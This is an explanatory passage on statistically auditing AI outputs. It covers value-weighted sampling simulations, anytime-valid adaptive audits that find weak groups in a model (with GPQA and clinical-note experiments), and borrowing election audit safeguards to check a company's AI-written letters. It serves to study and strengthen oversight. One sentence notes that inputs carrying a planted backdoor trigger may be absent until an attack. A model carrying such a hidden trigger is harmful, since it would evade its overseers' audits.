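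The main experiments are simulations. In 500 trials with a target range of five points at 95% confidence, drawing by value needed noticeably fewer investigations than drawing uniformly. Predictions within 10% of the truth reduced the number further. In a set of 200 simulated transactions, 40 of them large, predictions that mixed 90% truth with 10% random noise also saved work, but the saving shrank as the noise grew. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers helped fund the research, but the simulations don't show how much work its auditors would save on real accounts. The method also can't draw a sale that the company never recorded, just as a ballot audit can't draw a ballot missing from the manifest.

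### Looking for weak groups in an AI system

People who test AI systems often choose each new case based on the last result and stop when they feel they have learned enough. Ordinary statistical methods don't allow for this. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses e-processes to draw valid conclusions from such tests, after as few as 20 cases.

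A group of requests is a failure mode if it makes up at least a set share of the population, 5% in the experiments, and the system's accuracy on it is below a chosen threshold. The auditor repeatedly picks a group that looks weak, draws a random case from it, checks the answer and updates a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the threshold is 85% and the auditor bets that the group's accuracy is 75%. A wrong answer multiplies the score by 0.25/0.15, or 1.67, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.75/0.85, or 0.88. If no group's accuracy is below 85%, the expected score never rises above 1, whichever groups the auditor picks. Six wrong answers in a row from the start would raise the score above 20, which is enough to conclude at the 5% level that a failure mode exists.

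A second score tests the opposite claim, that the auditor's strategy settles on a failure mode within a set number of cases. If this score reaches 20, the system passes the audit. A pass alone does not show that the system has no weaknesses, because a poor auditor can miss them. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass certifies the whole system only in the limit of a very large budget, and only if the auditor is certain to find a failure mode eventually if one exists.

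The first experiment used GPQA, a set of science questions also used in the studies of best-of-N selection. It simulated a model by randomly assigning right and wrong answers to the 448 questions, with a weakness in chemistry. Accuracy in chemistry was 25% to 40% in the worst version and 60% to 77% in the mildest. Each audit was run 100 times, with at most 250 cases per run. An auditor who knew the weak group in advance could prove the weakness with 15 to 25 cases. An auditor who had to learn where the errors were did better than one who followed a fixed plan, such as sampling every subject equally. The fixed plans often passed models with a real weakness. When the simulated model had no weak group, the methods passed it at high rates, though the better auditors needed more cases.

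The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. People had already labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system matched the human labels 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. With a threshold of 83%, the learning auditor concentrated on the weak categories without being told which they were. The best version of the test found the problem with fewer notes than the fixed plans needed.

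A 5% group is large compared with the failures in earlier cases. The executive's scans were 0.2% of the discarded documents, and requests with a planted trigger may be absent until the attack. Lowering the minimum share would extend the definition to smaller groups, but the auditor would still have to find them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that when testers have no archive and generate their own cases, the verdict applies only to the mix of cases their generator produces.

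### Auditing the letters like an election

The electricity company could apply most of the election safeguards to its 100,000 letters. Before the draw, it would publish a cryptographic hash of the archive, a short code that would no longer match the archive if anyone changed a letter. A consumer group would roll the dice to select the sample. The company would take the number of letters from its customer accounts, not from the mail system. If the mail system had failed to log 4,000 letters, about 12 of the 300 draws would land on missing letters. Counting those as wrong would raise the limit on the error rate from 1% to about 6.4%, as with the 12 unsettled mathematics papers.

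The reviewer could also read one letter at a time, for as long as needed. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the letters are wrong, the reviewer could start with a score of 1, multiply it by 0.998/0.99 for every good letter and by 0.2 for every wrong one, and stop when it reaches 20. If every letter were good, this would take about 370 letters, compared with 299 for a sample of fixed size. But a wrong letter would add about 200 letters to the reading instead of causing the audit to fail.

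Election auditing methods fit other AI outputs less well. Nobody can add a ballot after an election closes, but a chatbot's population of outputs grows with every question. The company could fix the population by certifying one month's conversations at a time. Election auditors can also check the count against a record of the votes that the counting machine didn't produce. A reviewer can likewise check a letter about a late fee against the customer's account, but for a clinical summary or a long proof, the best available record may be another reader's opinion. In Zhou and colleagues' second experiment, the standard was agreement with human labels.

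The full hand count is the hardest part to copy. At three minutes each, reading 100,000 letters would take 5,000 hours. Before posting the letters, the company could fix them with less work by holding back the whole batch, having the model rewrite it under better instructions, and auditing the new batch. It can't do that with chatbot answers that customers have already acted on. The auditors could still refuse to certify those answers, but they could find and correct the wrong ones only by reading them all.
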